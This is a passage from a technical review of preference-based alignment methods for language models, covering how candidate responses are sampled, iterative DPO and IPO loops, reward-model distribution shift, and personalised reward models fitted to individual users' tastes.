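GPT-4o chose the response in each set that best expressed a target value. The researchers then adapted two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in four ways: putting ten chosen responses in the prompt as examples, fine-tuning on the chosen responses, fine-tuning followed by DPO, and fine-tuning followed by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that scores several responses to a prompt relative to one another. GPT-4o then compared each adapted model's answers with the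 original model's.

The table gives the win rates, in per cent, of the smaller model after DPO.

| Target value | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8 | 52.7 | 70.1 |
| Traditional | 48.9 | 56.3 | 81.2 |
| Self-expression | 67.6 | 63.2 | 95.8 |
| Survival | 50.9 | 61.6 | 80.8 |

Negatively correlated sampling gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of method, model and target value. For the three methods that changed the model's weights, win rates rose to roughly 70–90%, in many cases from near chance. The gains were smaller for secular-rational values, where these methods reached 55–70%, perhaps because the original models already leaned that way. Putting examples in the prompt gave mixed results, with win rates from 43% to 86%.

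The GRPO results are harder to interpret. To keep training from collapsing, the researchers adjusted the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and the penalty was often four to eight times higher for the independently written candidates. A higher penalty keeps a model closer to its starting point, which would reduce its win rate regardless of the candidates. With lower penalties, models trained on PRISM's original responses began answering "no" to almost everything. The DPO comparison is cleaner because the researchers set its penalty by model and target value, not by candidate source.

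GPT-4o supplied all the training labels and also scored the results. This helps isolate the effect of the candidates, because GPT-4o applied the same definition of each value throughout and the models still learned little from the independent samples. The results do not show that people would prefer the adapted models, because a person weighs values along with accuracy, tone and length, whereas GPT-4o looked for one value at a time. GPT-4o's accuracy on 120 hand-labelled pairs was 85.8% for the traditional–secular scale and 78.3% for the survival–self-expression scale, and a model could have raised its win rate by learning GPT-4o's mistakes.

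Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their positive result is weaker than their negative one. Failing to learn two of the broadest differences in values is enough to show a problem with ordinary sampling, but they would have to test many other preferences to show that negatively correlated sampling works in general.

### Do contrasting candidates distort people's choices?

Negatively correlated sampling changes the distribution of alternatives, so it can also change the normalised Borda counts. A kind of response that very few users would ask for may take up a quarter of the places in the candidate sets. Every other response is then compared with it far more often than it would be in ordinary use, and if raters have different preferences, this can change the order of responses that users see every day.

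The survey of 15,000 people shows that the options can affect the values researchers measure. The main analysis left out choices of the default answer because that answer usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave one side two of the four options. When Zhang and colleagues included those choices, people's scores shifted towards self-expression. A substantial share of people in every country still leaned towards survival values, so the variety did not come only from how the data were analysed.

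A set that contains only contrasting responses would also leave out what many people want. Americans chose the default answer 61% of the time, even with three contrasting alternatives beside it. Many people may prefer an answer that doesn't emphasise any particular values. The contrasting answers may also have seemed contrived, since a model wrote them to express different perspectives on a named scale. The survey results are consistent with both explanations, and the concern applies under either one.

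The researchers' later dataset, Community Alignment, partly allows for this. In the first turn of each conversation, raters saw three contrasting responses and one default answer, so the data show how often people preferred the default. In later turns, all four responses contrasted. The instructions also encouraged raters to raise subjects that reflected their values, so the conversations probably involve values more often than ordinary chatbot use does.

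Contrasting sets are therefore better for learning which kinds of answer different people like than for estimating how often a typical user wants each kind. To test this directly, researchers could have the same people choose from contrasting and ordinary sets, then check which choices better predict their satisfaction with single answers in everyday use. The Community Alignment experiments did not test this directly.

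Developers also create contrast in quality by generating several responses and keeping the ones a reward model scores highest and lowest. More of this contrast isn't always better either. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) compared pairs of the best and worst of six responses with random pairs, and in several cases DPO did better with the random pairs.

### When the policy writes its own candidates

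Many developers now repeat the cycle: they train a policy, collect comparisons of its responses, and use them to train the next version. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse one round of this process and then many. They mainly study identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. With unlimited data, its solution is

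π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(NBC(y|x)/β),

where π₀ is the reference policy and β the penalty strength, as in RLHF. The normalised Borda count takes the place of the reward.

In some sets of preferences, one response beats every other head to head. Chen and colleagues prove that no single sampling distribution makes IPO give that response the highest probability for every such set. For each set, however, some distribution does, and the ones they construct favour strong responses. A policy that already writes good answers may therefore be a better source of candidates than one that samples evenly. If preferences grow steadily stronger along a single ranking, as they do under Bradley–Terry, IPO ranks the responses correctly with any sampling distribution.

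Even then, sampling affects how strongly the policy favours the best response. Suppose a good answer has a Bradley–Terry score of 1, a decent one 0 and a useless one −5. If 90% of the alternatives are useless and the rest are split evenly between good and decent, the good and decent answers both win nearly all the time, and their normalised Borda counts differ by only 2.7 points. If only 10% are useless, the difference is 20.8 points. With β = 0.1, IPO multiplies the odds of the good answer over the decent one by 1.3 in the first case and 8.0 in the second. DPO would recover the same score gap from either sample, given unlimited data and a population that follows one Bradley–Terry model.

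This effect can reinforce itself over several rounds. A better policy produces fewer useless candidates. This increases the gap between good and decent answers, so the next policy concentrates more on the good ones. Chen and colleagues describe this loop with two settings. The first, λ, is the share of candidates that come from the current policy, with the rest coming from a fixed source. The second, α, controls how closely the reference policy follows the current one, from 0 (it never changes) to 1 (the current policy replaces it every round).

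When people agree on a ranking in the sense above and no two responses are tied throughout, the policy eventually gives all its probability to one response if α is 1. With α below 1, some variety survives, but less as λ/[β(1 − α)] grows. The loop can therefore remove the variety that the next round of comparisons needs.

If preferences form a cycle, the policy may never settle. Suppose there are three responses, each of which beats the next with probability 1/2 + a, and both the fixed source and the original reference policy treat them equally. The policy oscillates if

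α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1.

With 70% wins (a = 0.2), a fixed reference (α = 0) and β = 0.1, the left-hand side is 1.33 when the current policy generates all candidates. It falls to 0.33 when half come from the fixed source, and a policy that starts near an even split then returns to that split.

Chen and colleagues also ran the loop on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people scored on several qualities. For each pair of the four responses to a prompt, they picked one quality at random and converted the difference in scores into a win probability. Of the 5,042 sets of preferences they kept, 118 contained a cycle and 4,924 followed a strong ranking. Raising α or λ/β generally increased the oscillation in the cyclic cases and reduced variety in the others.

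The researchers did these calculations with four fixed responses and did not train a language model on them. A real model can write a response that did not exist in the previous round, which the calculations leave out. Cycles were rare even though changing the quality from pair to pair makes them more likely, so the loss of variety seems the more pressing concern.

New candidates can still be worth collecting. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) improved the responses between rounds of DPO and compared this with keeping the old responses and updating only the reference policy. Keeping the old responses led to a lower win rate on prompts unlike those in training. General benchmarks showed no consistent sign that the model was exploiting flaws in its reward.

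### When responses leave the reward model's training data

If developers don't collect new comparisons, the reward model has to score a changing policy's responses using what it learned from the original policy's responses. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) distinguishes this shift in responses from a shift in prompts. Even if users keep asking the same questions, the policy's answers can move away from those in the reward model's training data.

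Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) prove in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that more comparisons of the original policy's responses don't necessarily make the reward model more accurate on the new policy's responses. Their argument applies when the reward model is not flexible enough to match people's preferences exactly. The model then learns the best approximation for the original policy's responses, which is generally not the best one for the new policy's. Similarly, when you fit a straight line to a curve, the best line depends on where the data points are, and adding points in the same region won't make the line fit elsewhere.

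Their correction reuses the existing labels. If π₁ is the policy that wrote the candidates and π the current one, each comparison gets the weight

w = [π(y⁺|x) · π(y⁻|x)] / [π₁(y⁺|x) · π₁(y⁻|x)].

The method gives more weight to comparisons between responses that the current policy would probably write. Developers can compute the weights without new labels or samples because they know the probabilities that the current policy and the policy that generated the responses assign to each response. Retraining the reward model after every update would take too much computation, so the researchers retrain it at intervals. In summarisation and chatbot experiments, the method produced better policies than standard RLHF and DPO.

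Long responses can make the weights extreme. If the current policy makes each word of two 300-word responses just 1% more likely, their comparison gets a weight of about 390, so a few comparisons may dominate the training. The researchers' error bound grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. Developers can shrink the weights towards 1, but that brings back some of the original bias. Weighting also can't help the reward model learn about a kind of response that is absent from the comparisons.

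DPO is affected too. Zhang and Ranganath show that its loss can fall while the policy gets worse. Suppose a policy writes a good response 30% of the time, a mediocre one 30% and a bad one 40%, and the data compare only the good and mediocre ones. Training then changes these shares to 20%, 5% and 75%. The loss falls because the good response is now four times as likely as the mediocre one. But if better responses always win, the new policy beats the old one only 35% of the time. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend measuring the win rate on newly written responses when deciding which version of a model to keep.

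Directly optimising the win rate avoids this mismatch in theory, but it was difficult in practice. In experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, RLHF fell well short of the win rates that theory predicted, even when the reward came from the judge that scored the results instead of a learned reward model. Success in reducing the training loss predicted the win rate better than the choice of objective did.

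Recent measurements suggest that the damage from shifting responses varies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracked a policy trained on medical questions, with a reward based on written criteria instead of comparisons. The reward and a separate measure of quality rose together until about step 240, when the quality score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the reward had risen to 72%, but the quality score had fallen to about 28%. On science questions, the quality score fell 22 points from its peak.

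*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a case where the reward stayed reliable during training. The researchers calibrated a model judge without using any of Qwen3-1.7B's own answers, then used it to train that model. Over 100 steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers, so the policy did not learn to exploit the judge's errors. However, these tasks had answer keys, and correctness does not depend on who is asking. The run was also short. In the other study, the decline on medical questions began only after about 240 steps, although steps in the two studies may not be equivalent.

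Measuring how far new responses are from the reward model's training data may not reliably detect problems. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared policies trained by DPO with different values of β, measuring how far their responses were from the average internal state for the training responses. Policies with a higher β wrote responses closer to that average, but several reward models disagreed more about how to score them. This was probably because the responses were less varied and fell in a narrow region where the reward models happened to differ.

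The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends watching for disagreement among evaluators and for responses that score unusually well but do poorly on independent checks. It also advises developers to test the policy with something other than the reward model used to train it.

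## Shared reward features with separate weights for each person

Film services often predict individual tastes by matrix factorisation. The service gives every subscriber a short list of numbers (the user vector) and every film a list of the same length (the item vector). To predict a rating, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The service fits all the vectors to past ratings, without anyone deciding in advance what the entries mean. The first entry, for example, might end up measuring how violent a film is in the item vector and how much a subscriber likes violence in the user vector.

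A film's vector comes from its own ratings, so a film with one rating gets an unreliable vector and an unrated film gets none. Every newly written response starts out unrated. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *LoRe* that learning a vector for each possible response in advance is infeasible, because the number of possible texts is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text length. Even with the smallest figures they mention, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a length of 2,048, there are about 10⁹²²⁶ possible texts.

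Reward models without users avoid this problem by computing scores from the text, and the same can be done with the item vector. The reward becomes

r(x, y, u) = w_u · φ(x, y),

where φ(x, y) is a list of reward features that a network computes from prompt x and response y, and w_u holds the weights of user u. Everybody shares φ, so every comparison helps to train it. Only the weights are personal.

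Suppose the two features are brevity and sourcing, and two responses to a prompt have feature values P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.2, 0.8). A user with weights (2, 0.5) scores P at 1.85 and Q at 0.80, so they prefer P with probability σ(1.05) = 0.74. A user with weights (0.5, 2) scores them at 0.65 and 1.70, and prefers P with probability 0.26. A single reward model with the average of the two users' weights, (1.25, 1.25), would score both responses at 1.25, although neither user is indifferent. If the two users are equally common, giving everyone the same response matches their choice half the time, while giving each user their likely favourite matches it 74% of the time.

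The data determine the rewards, but many combinations of features and weights produce the same rewards, so the fitted features need not correspond to single qualities such as brevity or sourcing. For example, if the features were "brevity plus sourcing" and "brevity minus sourcing", weights of 1.25 and 0.75 would give the first user the same scores as before.

### Training the features and fitting a new user

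Three groups proposed this model at about the same time. Bose and colleagues call theirs LoRe. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, call theirs a reward-feature model. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call theirs PReF. All three follow the same basic procedure:

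1. Collect comparisons with rater IDs.
2. Take a language model or an existing reward model and replace its single output with several, one for each reward feature. Give each rater a list of weights of the same length.
3. Fit the features and all the weights together by minimising the average of −log σ(w_u · [φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻)]).
4. For an unseen user, whose labels were not in the training data, freeze the features and fit only the weights to a few of that user's comparisons. This is ordinary logistic regression, which has no misleading local optima.
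5. Use the personal reward to choose among candidate responses or to steer the policy. Some steering methods train one policy for each feature and then blend them according to the user's weights.

Barreto and colleagues train the whole network in the third step and put no restrictions on the weights. Bose and colleagues keep the network frozen and learn only a linear map from 4,096 numbers, taken from an existing reward model, to the reward features. LoRe's weights must also be non-negative and add up to one. The model therefore can't use a negative weight for a user who dislikes what others like, and needs a second feature that points the other way.

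PReF changes how training starts and how it fits new users. Learning features and weights together is unstable because each depends on the other, and a poor random start can lead to a poor solution. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore arrange the labels in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of responses. They then use singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to approximate a table by a few underlying factors, to get starting values for the features and weights. Training then proceeds as in the third step, with a penalty on large weights.

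For a new user, PReF picks the question whose answer it can predict least confidently. Let Δ be the difference between the features of two responses. PReF looks for the pair with the largest value of

Δᵀ H⁻¹ Δ, where H = Σ σ′(w · Δₛ) Δₛ Δₛᵀ + κI.

The sum runs over the questions the user has already answered, w is the current estimate of their weights, and κ is the strength of the penalty. H measures how much the answers so far have revealed about the weights in each direction. In the example, P and Q differ by (0.7, −0.7), so choosing between them shows only how much the user values brevity relative to sourcing. After several such questions, the formula favours asking the user to compare a short, well-sourced response with a long, unsourced one, which differ by (0.7, 0.7). In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

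### Ideal points and prototypes

A linear weight on brevity implies that a user wants either as much of it as possible or as little as possible. The ideal-point model, which Clyde Coombs introduced in 1950, instead gives each user a preferred amount. If a user's ideal brevity is 0.6, they prefer a response at 0.5 to one at 0.2 or 0.9 because 0.5 is closer to the ideal.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, apply this idea to generated responses. In one version of their model, the reward is

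r(x, y, u) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_u)‖²,

where f maps texts into a space in which distance reflects how different they seem to people. The user's ideal point a_u is a weighted average of K prototype points that all users share. To add a new user, the developer has to fit only the K weights. In a second version, each prototype is a function of the prompt, so the ideal can change from one request to the next.

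The two approaches are closely related. With a single feature b and ideal a, the reward is −(b − a)² = −b² + 2ab − a². The −a² term is the same for every response, so it cancels in a comparison. This leaves two shared features, b² and b, with the same weight on b² for everyone and a personal weight on b. Bose and colleagues also note that PAL's second version is a special case of their own formula.

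PAL represents each user as a weighted average of prototypes, so it can't represent preferences outside the range they span. If the prototypes represent preferences for long and short responses, PAL can place a user anywhere between the two, but it can't represent someone who wants even longer responses or cares mainly about sources. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest learning new prototypes as new users arrive.

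### Tests against one reward for everybody

The table gives the accuracy of two of the methods on held-out comparisons from unseen users. The baseline in each row is a Bradley–Terry model with the same reward for everybody.

| Method and data | Training raters (labels each) | Unseen users (labels each) | Accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-feature model, UltraFeedback with simulated tastes | 60 (about 3,200) | 500 (10) | 70.5% | 62.6% |
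| LoRe, PersonalLLM with simulated tastes | 1,000 (45) | 1,000 (9) | 93.3% | 86.4% |
| LoRe, summaries of Reddit posts | 20 (150) | 20 (50) | 66.7% | 64.3% |
| LoRe, PRISM | 643 (about 4) | 643 (about 4) | 71.0% | 61.0% |

Barreto and colleagues simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or its share of adverbs. The model didn't have access to these properties and had to learn its own features. Its accuracy for new users rose from 55% with one label to 59% with five, 71% with ten, 77% with 30 and 79% with 90. With five labels or fewer, it did worse than the baseline, a model that ignored differences between users. The adapted model also chose better than the baseline among up to 40 new responses from different language models.

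The same study tested whether the training needs rater IDs. The researchers took the baseline's features, which were learned without rater IDs, and fitted personal weights to them with ten labels per user. Accuracy was 62.9%, almost the same as the baseline's 62.6%. Features that predict the average opinion had apparently lost the information needed to tell these users' preferences apart.

The simulated users in the first two rows suit the methods well. Barreto and colleagues' users add up 13 properties with weights of 1 or −1, and each PersonalLLM user is a weighted average of ten existing reward models, which is the form LoRe assumes. These tests show that the methods can recover such preferences when they exist. Barreto and colleagues also used existing reward models as simulated users. In each round, their model trained on all but one of these reward models and then adapted to the one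 left out, using 50 labels. It matched or beat the baselines in most cases, but only after the researchers had removed every example on which two or fewer of the reward models disagreed with the majority.

PAL also did well in its main language test, which used Reddit summaries relabelled so that a majority of raters always preferred the longer summary and a minority the shorter one. With two prototypes and ten labels per unseen user, PAL predicted 91.6% of the unseen users' choices, against about 55% for both ordinary DPO and a personalised version of it. The case for personalisation was weaker on real choices between images, where Chen and colleagues report that a single prototype, which means no personalisation, was enough to beat the best existing model. They suspect that strict instructions had made the raters judge alike. When they tinted images red or blue and gave two groups of simulated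 users opposite tastes in colour, PAL was 95.2% accurate, against 75.4% for a single reward model.

To test PReF on people, Shenfeld and colleagues learned the features from a dataset of 84 simulated users with 100 labels each, then recruited 28 volunteers who each made 30 choices. They used the first 15 choices to fit the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between an answer from GPT-4o and a version of it adapted to those weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The experiment did not test answers adapted to someone else's weights, so part of the gain may come from changes that most people would like.

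### Splitting the weights into a shared and a personal part

LoRe's result on PRISM has not held up. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found a fault in the code that Bose and colleagues had released. The code stored each preferred response as plain text but each rejected one as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation. After the correction, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, roughly the same as the reward model it started from. Bose and colleagues confirmed in correspondence that the fault had affected their reported accuracies. Their published figure was 71%, far below 98%, so it's unclear how much of it the fault explains, but it can't be used as evidence until someone repeats the test with corrected code.

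Eldagla and colleagues then asked whether the personal weights contribute anything. They split each user's weights into two parts,

w_u = w̄ + δ_u,

where w̄ is the same for everybody and δ_u is the user's departure from it. Setting δ_u to zero after training leaves one shared reward, and the resulting loss of accuracy shows what the personal part was worth. Weights could be negative, and separate penalties kept the two parts small.

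The researchers fitted the model to 200 raters from Community Alignment with a median of 225 comparisons each, far more than most preference datasets provide. Accuracy was about three percentage points higher than that of the original reward model, but all of the gain came from the shared part, and removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The result was the same without a penalty on the personal part, and for the 37 raters with at least 250 comparisons. Adapting to 60 unseen users did not help either. With five labels per user, accuracy was 1.2 points lower than with the shared weights, and the difference shrank towards zero with more labels. In PRISM, which has much less data per person, a user's own weights predicted their choices no better than those of another user chosen at random.

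The method can find individual preferences that researchers build into the data. With 60 simulated users who had distinct and often opposite tastes, a user's own fitted weights predicted 91% of their choices, compared with 52% for one set of weights shared by all users. When researchers built two opposing tastes into the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. A simple fitting error is therefore unlikely to explain the failure on the original data.

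The features could still be at fault. Eldagla and colleagues used frozen features from a reward model trained on pooled preferences. Barreto and colleagues found no benefit from personal weights on much the same kind of features. The planted tastes don't rule this out, because the researchers defined them using the same frozen features. If people differ over something those features leave out, this study would not have detected it. Training the whole network with rater IDs, as Barreto and colleagues did, might reveal such differences, but they had thousands of simulated labels per rater.

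### When nobody else has judged the same response

The formula r = w_u · φ(x, y) does not require two people to judge the same response. If one rater chooses a brief recipe over a long one and another chooses a long tax explanation over a brief one, a shared feature for brevity makes their choices comparable. But a flexible network could also explain both choices by learning that recipes should be short and tax explanations long, even if the raters have the same taste. If the two raters had made opposite choices about the same pair, no shared reward could fit both labels. Having raters judge the same pairs can therefore give direct evidence of disagreement, which the model must otherwise infer from responses it treats as similar.

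PReF's table is useful only if several raters have labelled the same pairs. The way PRISM was collected prevents this, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate raters until each prompt had 50 sets of preferences. They call the learning problem ill-posed for most existing datasets, which lack overlapping labels.

If every response has one rater, no two rows of the table have an entry in the same column, and the decomposition produces no factors common to several raters. With missing entries set to zero, each factor corresponds to one rater, and the factors are ranked by how many labels each rater gave. A developer could still start from random values and fit the features to the text, which would make PReF similar to the other two methods. But in Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, random starts made the results vary much more from run to run.

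*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) relies even more on overlap. It builds a graph with a point for each user and each response. A positive line joins a user to a response they preferred, and a negative line joins them to one they rejected. A neural network passes information along the lines, so users who liked the same responses, or whose neighbours did, end up with similar vectors. A language model then uses a user's vector to score any text, including responses not in the graph.

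CoPL adds a new user without any training. It finds existing users who preferred some of the same responses and averages their vectors, giving more weight to those whose predicted choices agree better with the new user's labels.

Choi and colleagues simulated 10,000 users with four kinds of taste. Each user labelled 16 pairs from a common survey of 25,993, or about six labels per pair. On pairs outside the survey, a 2-billion-parameter model correctly predicted 62.6% of choices for users in the training data and 61.6% for 100 new users. A single shared reward reached about 56% for both groups. Replacing the vectors from the graph with ordinary learned ones cut accuracy for users in the training data to 56.8%, so nearly all the gain came from the overlap between the pairs that different users labelled.

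If each response has only one rater, the graph splits into separate clusters, each containing one user and the responses they rated. No information can pass between users, and a new user has no neighbours to average.

The experiment also shows that prediction is easier in a fixed pool. The graph network correctly predicted a user's choice 90% of the time on survey pairs that the user had not labelled, because other users had labelled them. On pairs outside the survey, the language model was correct 62.6% of the time. Part of the drop comes from the small model's limited ability to tell the responses apart, since separate reward models trained with full knowledge of each user's type did no better.

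A developer can create overlap by asking every rater to label some pairs from a common pool and spend the rest of their labels on new responses. The 2,582 Community Alignment prompts with at least ten raters each could supply this pool. Tests of personalisation also benefit from a common pool. Eldagla and colleagues point out that if each simulated user judged only responses written for them, a model could predict the winners by recognising which responses had been written for somebody, without learning how users differ.

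### More raters or more labels from each

A developer with a fixed budget can pay many people for a few labels or a few people for many. Barreto and colleagues derived an error bound that bears on this choice. It covers the gap between a model's average loss on the training labels and its average loss over the whole population. With m raters drawn at random from that population and n labels from each, the gap is at most

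[ g + √( g² + 18gm(A/n + B) ) ] / 3m, with g = ln(2/δ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. The losses are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A is the variance of the loss among one rater's comparisons, averaged over raters. B is the variance of the average loss from one rater to another.

More labels per rater reduce only the term A/n. B remains however large n becomes, because the number of raters has not grown. Suppose A is 0.04, B is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. With 20 raters and ten labels each, the bound is 0.156. Unlimited labels from the same 20 raters would lower it only to 0.148. If the 200 labels came from 200 raters instead, the bound would be 0.050. For a fixed total number of labels, one label per rater always gives the lowest bound.

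However, one label per rater is useless for fitting personal weights. Whatever the features are, the model can predict a rater's only label almost perfectly by setting that rater's weights to a large multiple of the difference between the two responses' features. The training loss then approaches zero even if the network has learned no useful features. More generally, d weights can usually fit any d labels, so with 32 features, a rater must give more than 32 labels before those labels begin to test the features. Penalties on the weights, or LoRe's restrictions, reduce this problem, but one label still isn't informative about several tastes.

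The bound doesn't show this difficulty because it applies to a model fixed in advance. A second bound covers models chosen by training, and it grows with the complexity of the set of possible models. To apply that bound to a reward-feature model that adapts to new people, Barreto and colleagues treat fitting the weights as part of the model, which collects a small set of extra labels from a person, fits the weights, and then makes its prediction. Each rater then has to supply one label in addition to those used for fitting, so if fitting takes 30 labels, each rater supplies 31.

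Chen and colleagues' theory for PAL leads to a similar division. They analyse a version with linear maps, D features and K prototypes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the excess error for a new user is at most

√[(D² + DK²)/N] + √(K/m),

where N is the number of training users and m is now the number of labels from the new user. The first term falls only with more training users, and the second only with more labels from the newcomer, who needs a number roughly in proportion to K. The first term is demanding. With 1,000 features, it calls for something on the order of a million users, although a real problem may be much easier than the worst case.

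Both analyses therefore favour collecting enough labels from each rater to fit the weights, then spending the rest of the budget on more raters. Barreto and colleagues' experiments partly support this, since accuracy for new users improved as the number of training raters rose from 20 to 100. But the experiments kept the number of labels per rater roughly constant, so the total number of labels also grew fivefold, whereas a direct test would hold the total fixed.

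### Raters who differ in the right ways

Even a large number of raters may not be enough to learn the features correctly if they all have the same weights. Suppose every rater in the example has weights of (2, 0.5). Their choices depend only on the total 2 × brevity + 0.5 × sourcing for each response. A model that wrongly gives P the features (0.7, 0.9) instead of (0.9, 0.1) still gives it the correct score of 1.85, so its predictions for these raters are perfect, and adding more raters like them would not expose the mistake. If someone with weights of (0.5, 2) then joins, the model scores P at 2.15 and Q at 1.70 and recommends P, although this person would choose Q 74% of the time.

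Kang (2026) turns this idea into a formal condition in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*. The raters' weights must cover every direction in which an error in the features could change which response is best for some user. If g is the error in a response's features, the average of (w_u · g)² over users and responses must stay above some positive minimum for every set of wrong features that would lead to worse recommendations. In the example, g is (−0.2, 0.8), and its product with (2, 0.5) is zero. If half the raters had weights of (0.5, 2), the average for this response would be 1.125, and their choices would show that the features were wrong.

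Kang measures success by regret, the reward a user loses when the system's top-ranked response isn't their best one. If the condition holds, a simple system that always acts on its current estimates has bounded total regret, however long it runs. If the condition fails, total regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds for every learner in a broad class. For training on existing data, the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision if the condition holds.

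These theorems apply to a fixed, finite set of users who all supply labels, so they don't directly cover the newcomer in the example. They also assume that each user's best response beats every alternative by at least a fixed amount. A language model can almost always change one word of that response, so the assumption makes sense only if such versions count as the same response. Kang suggests ignoring differences too small for people to notice.

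A developer can't easily check the condition, because it refers to people's true weights rather than the fitted ones. In Eldagla and colleagues' study, users' fitted weights gave nearly the same reward as the shared weights. The raters may have wanted much the same things, or their tastes may have differed in ways the frozen features could not express. Recruiting a more varied group would help in the first case, but the second would require better features.

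## Inferring a person's preferences from past choices or written profiles

Fitting weights requires solving a small estimation problem for each new user. The alternative is to train one reward model, r(x, y, c), that takes the prompt x, the response y, and evidence c about the person, such as past choices or a written description. The model learns from many users how such evidence relates to their choices, so a new user only has to supply c.

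Take a user called Mara, who has made three comparisons:

- For a pasta recipe, she chose a bare list of steps over a version that opened with a story about Naples.
- For a question about a tax rule, she chose an explanation with links to official guidance over one without links.
- For a complaint about a late train, she chose a three-sentence letter over a full page.

Suppose a user asks what to write to a friend whose mother has died. One candidate is a note of two plain sentences, and the other is a warmer letter of three paragraphs. The user's history suggests that she likes short answers and sources, but it contains nothing about condolences.

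### Vectors learned from IDs or comparisons

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, use a rater ID as the main evidence. Their method, P-RLHF, keeps a table with an entry for each user,

e_u = e₀ + o_u,

where e₀ is common to everyone and o_u is the user's personal offset. The model places these vectors in front of the prompt as if they were extra words. Training adjusts the table and the language model together, using a version of DPO that mixes a loss for the user's own entry with a loss for e₀ alone. The result is a personalised policy.

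P-RLHF gives unseen users the generic embedding e₀, so Mara's three comparisons have no effect until the developer adds her to the table and resumes training. A written self-description would affect the model's answers immediately, because the model also accepts such text as input. On PRISM, GPT-4o judged answers for 20 users, and P-RLHF beat or tied with ordinary DPO in 62% to 66% of 76 cases when both had the users' self-descriptions. Li and colleagues counted ties as wins for both sides, so a win rate slightly above 50% would not show an advantage.

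*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) replaces the table with an encoder, a network that converts a user's comparisons into a probability distribution over a short vector z. A second network computes the reward r(x, y, z). The encoder processes Mara's comparisons once, without further training, and a wide distribution means they leave her taste uncertain. In tests on PRISM by Cai, Li and colleagues (*One Adapts to Any*, 2026), this method (VPL) predicted 64.0% of unseen users' choices, compared with 64.2% for one shared reward. A later variant, *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), reduces the vector's influence on the reward when the comparisons give a weak signal.

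### Written summaries and personas

Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a vector can lose information that a text would keep. In their method, PLUS, one language model writes a summary of the user and a reward model scores responses with that summary as context. Training alternates between the two. The reward model learns to predict choices from the current summaries, and reinforcement learning then trains the summariser with the reward

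log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z)),

where z is now the summary. The better a summary helps to predict a choice, the higher its reward.

An untrained summariser might write that Mara cooks, pays tax and travels by train. These facts are true but hardly help predict which of two answers she prefers. If the summary gives her preferred answer a lead of only 0.1, the summariser's reward is −0.64. A summary that mentions short answers and sources might produce a lead of 1.5 and a reward of −0.20, so training favours summaries like this.

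PLUS handles a new user by generating one summary. The summariser can work from past conversations without preference labels, and the user can read and correct the summary. *RLPF* (2024) had already used feedback from predictions to train a model to summarise people's activity histories, and it also stressed that users could edit the summaries. On PRISM, GPT-4o's answers with a PLUS summary in the prompt won 72% of comparisons against its default answers.

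Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, leave the language model unchanged and search for a good prompt about each user:

1. The model sees one of the user's past comparisons without the answer. It predicts the choice and explains why the user might have made it.
2. The procedure discards explanations that led to a wrong prediction. It repeats this ten times on random subsets and keeps the set that best predicts some held-back choices.
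3. The model writes a persona from the surviving explanations.
4. A similar search picks the past comparisons that are most useful as examples.

The persona and examples then go into the prompt of a judge model. Adding a new user takes many model calls but no training. Three comparisons are hardly enough, since the procedure must set some of them aside. Ryan and colleagues' benchmark includes only users with at least five.

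A random guess between two outputs is right half the time, so correctly predicting a person's choice is only weak evidence for the explanation behind the prediction. For example, "Mara is an experienced cook" and "Mara dislikes anecdotes" both predict the same choice of recipe, so either could end up in the persona inferred from it.

With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, the full procedure raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena conversations from 56.7% to 62.0%. The examples without the persona also gave 62.0%, but the persona without the examples gave 53.7%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the persona alone raised accuracy from 53.7% to 57.4%. These figures have margins of error of about four points, so the value of the persona is uncertain. However, the best prompt for the larger model included examples on both datasets.

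### Criteria written for each prompt

SynthesizeMe uses the same persona for every request. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model that writes a new persona for each request. The model takes the prompt, the candidates, three past comparisons and any preferences the user has stated. It then describes what the user probably wants in this situation, sets weighted criteria and scores the candidates.

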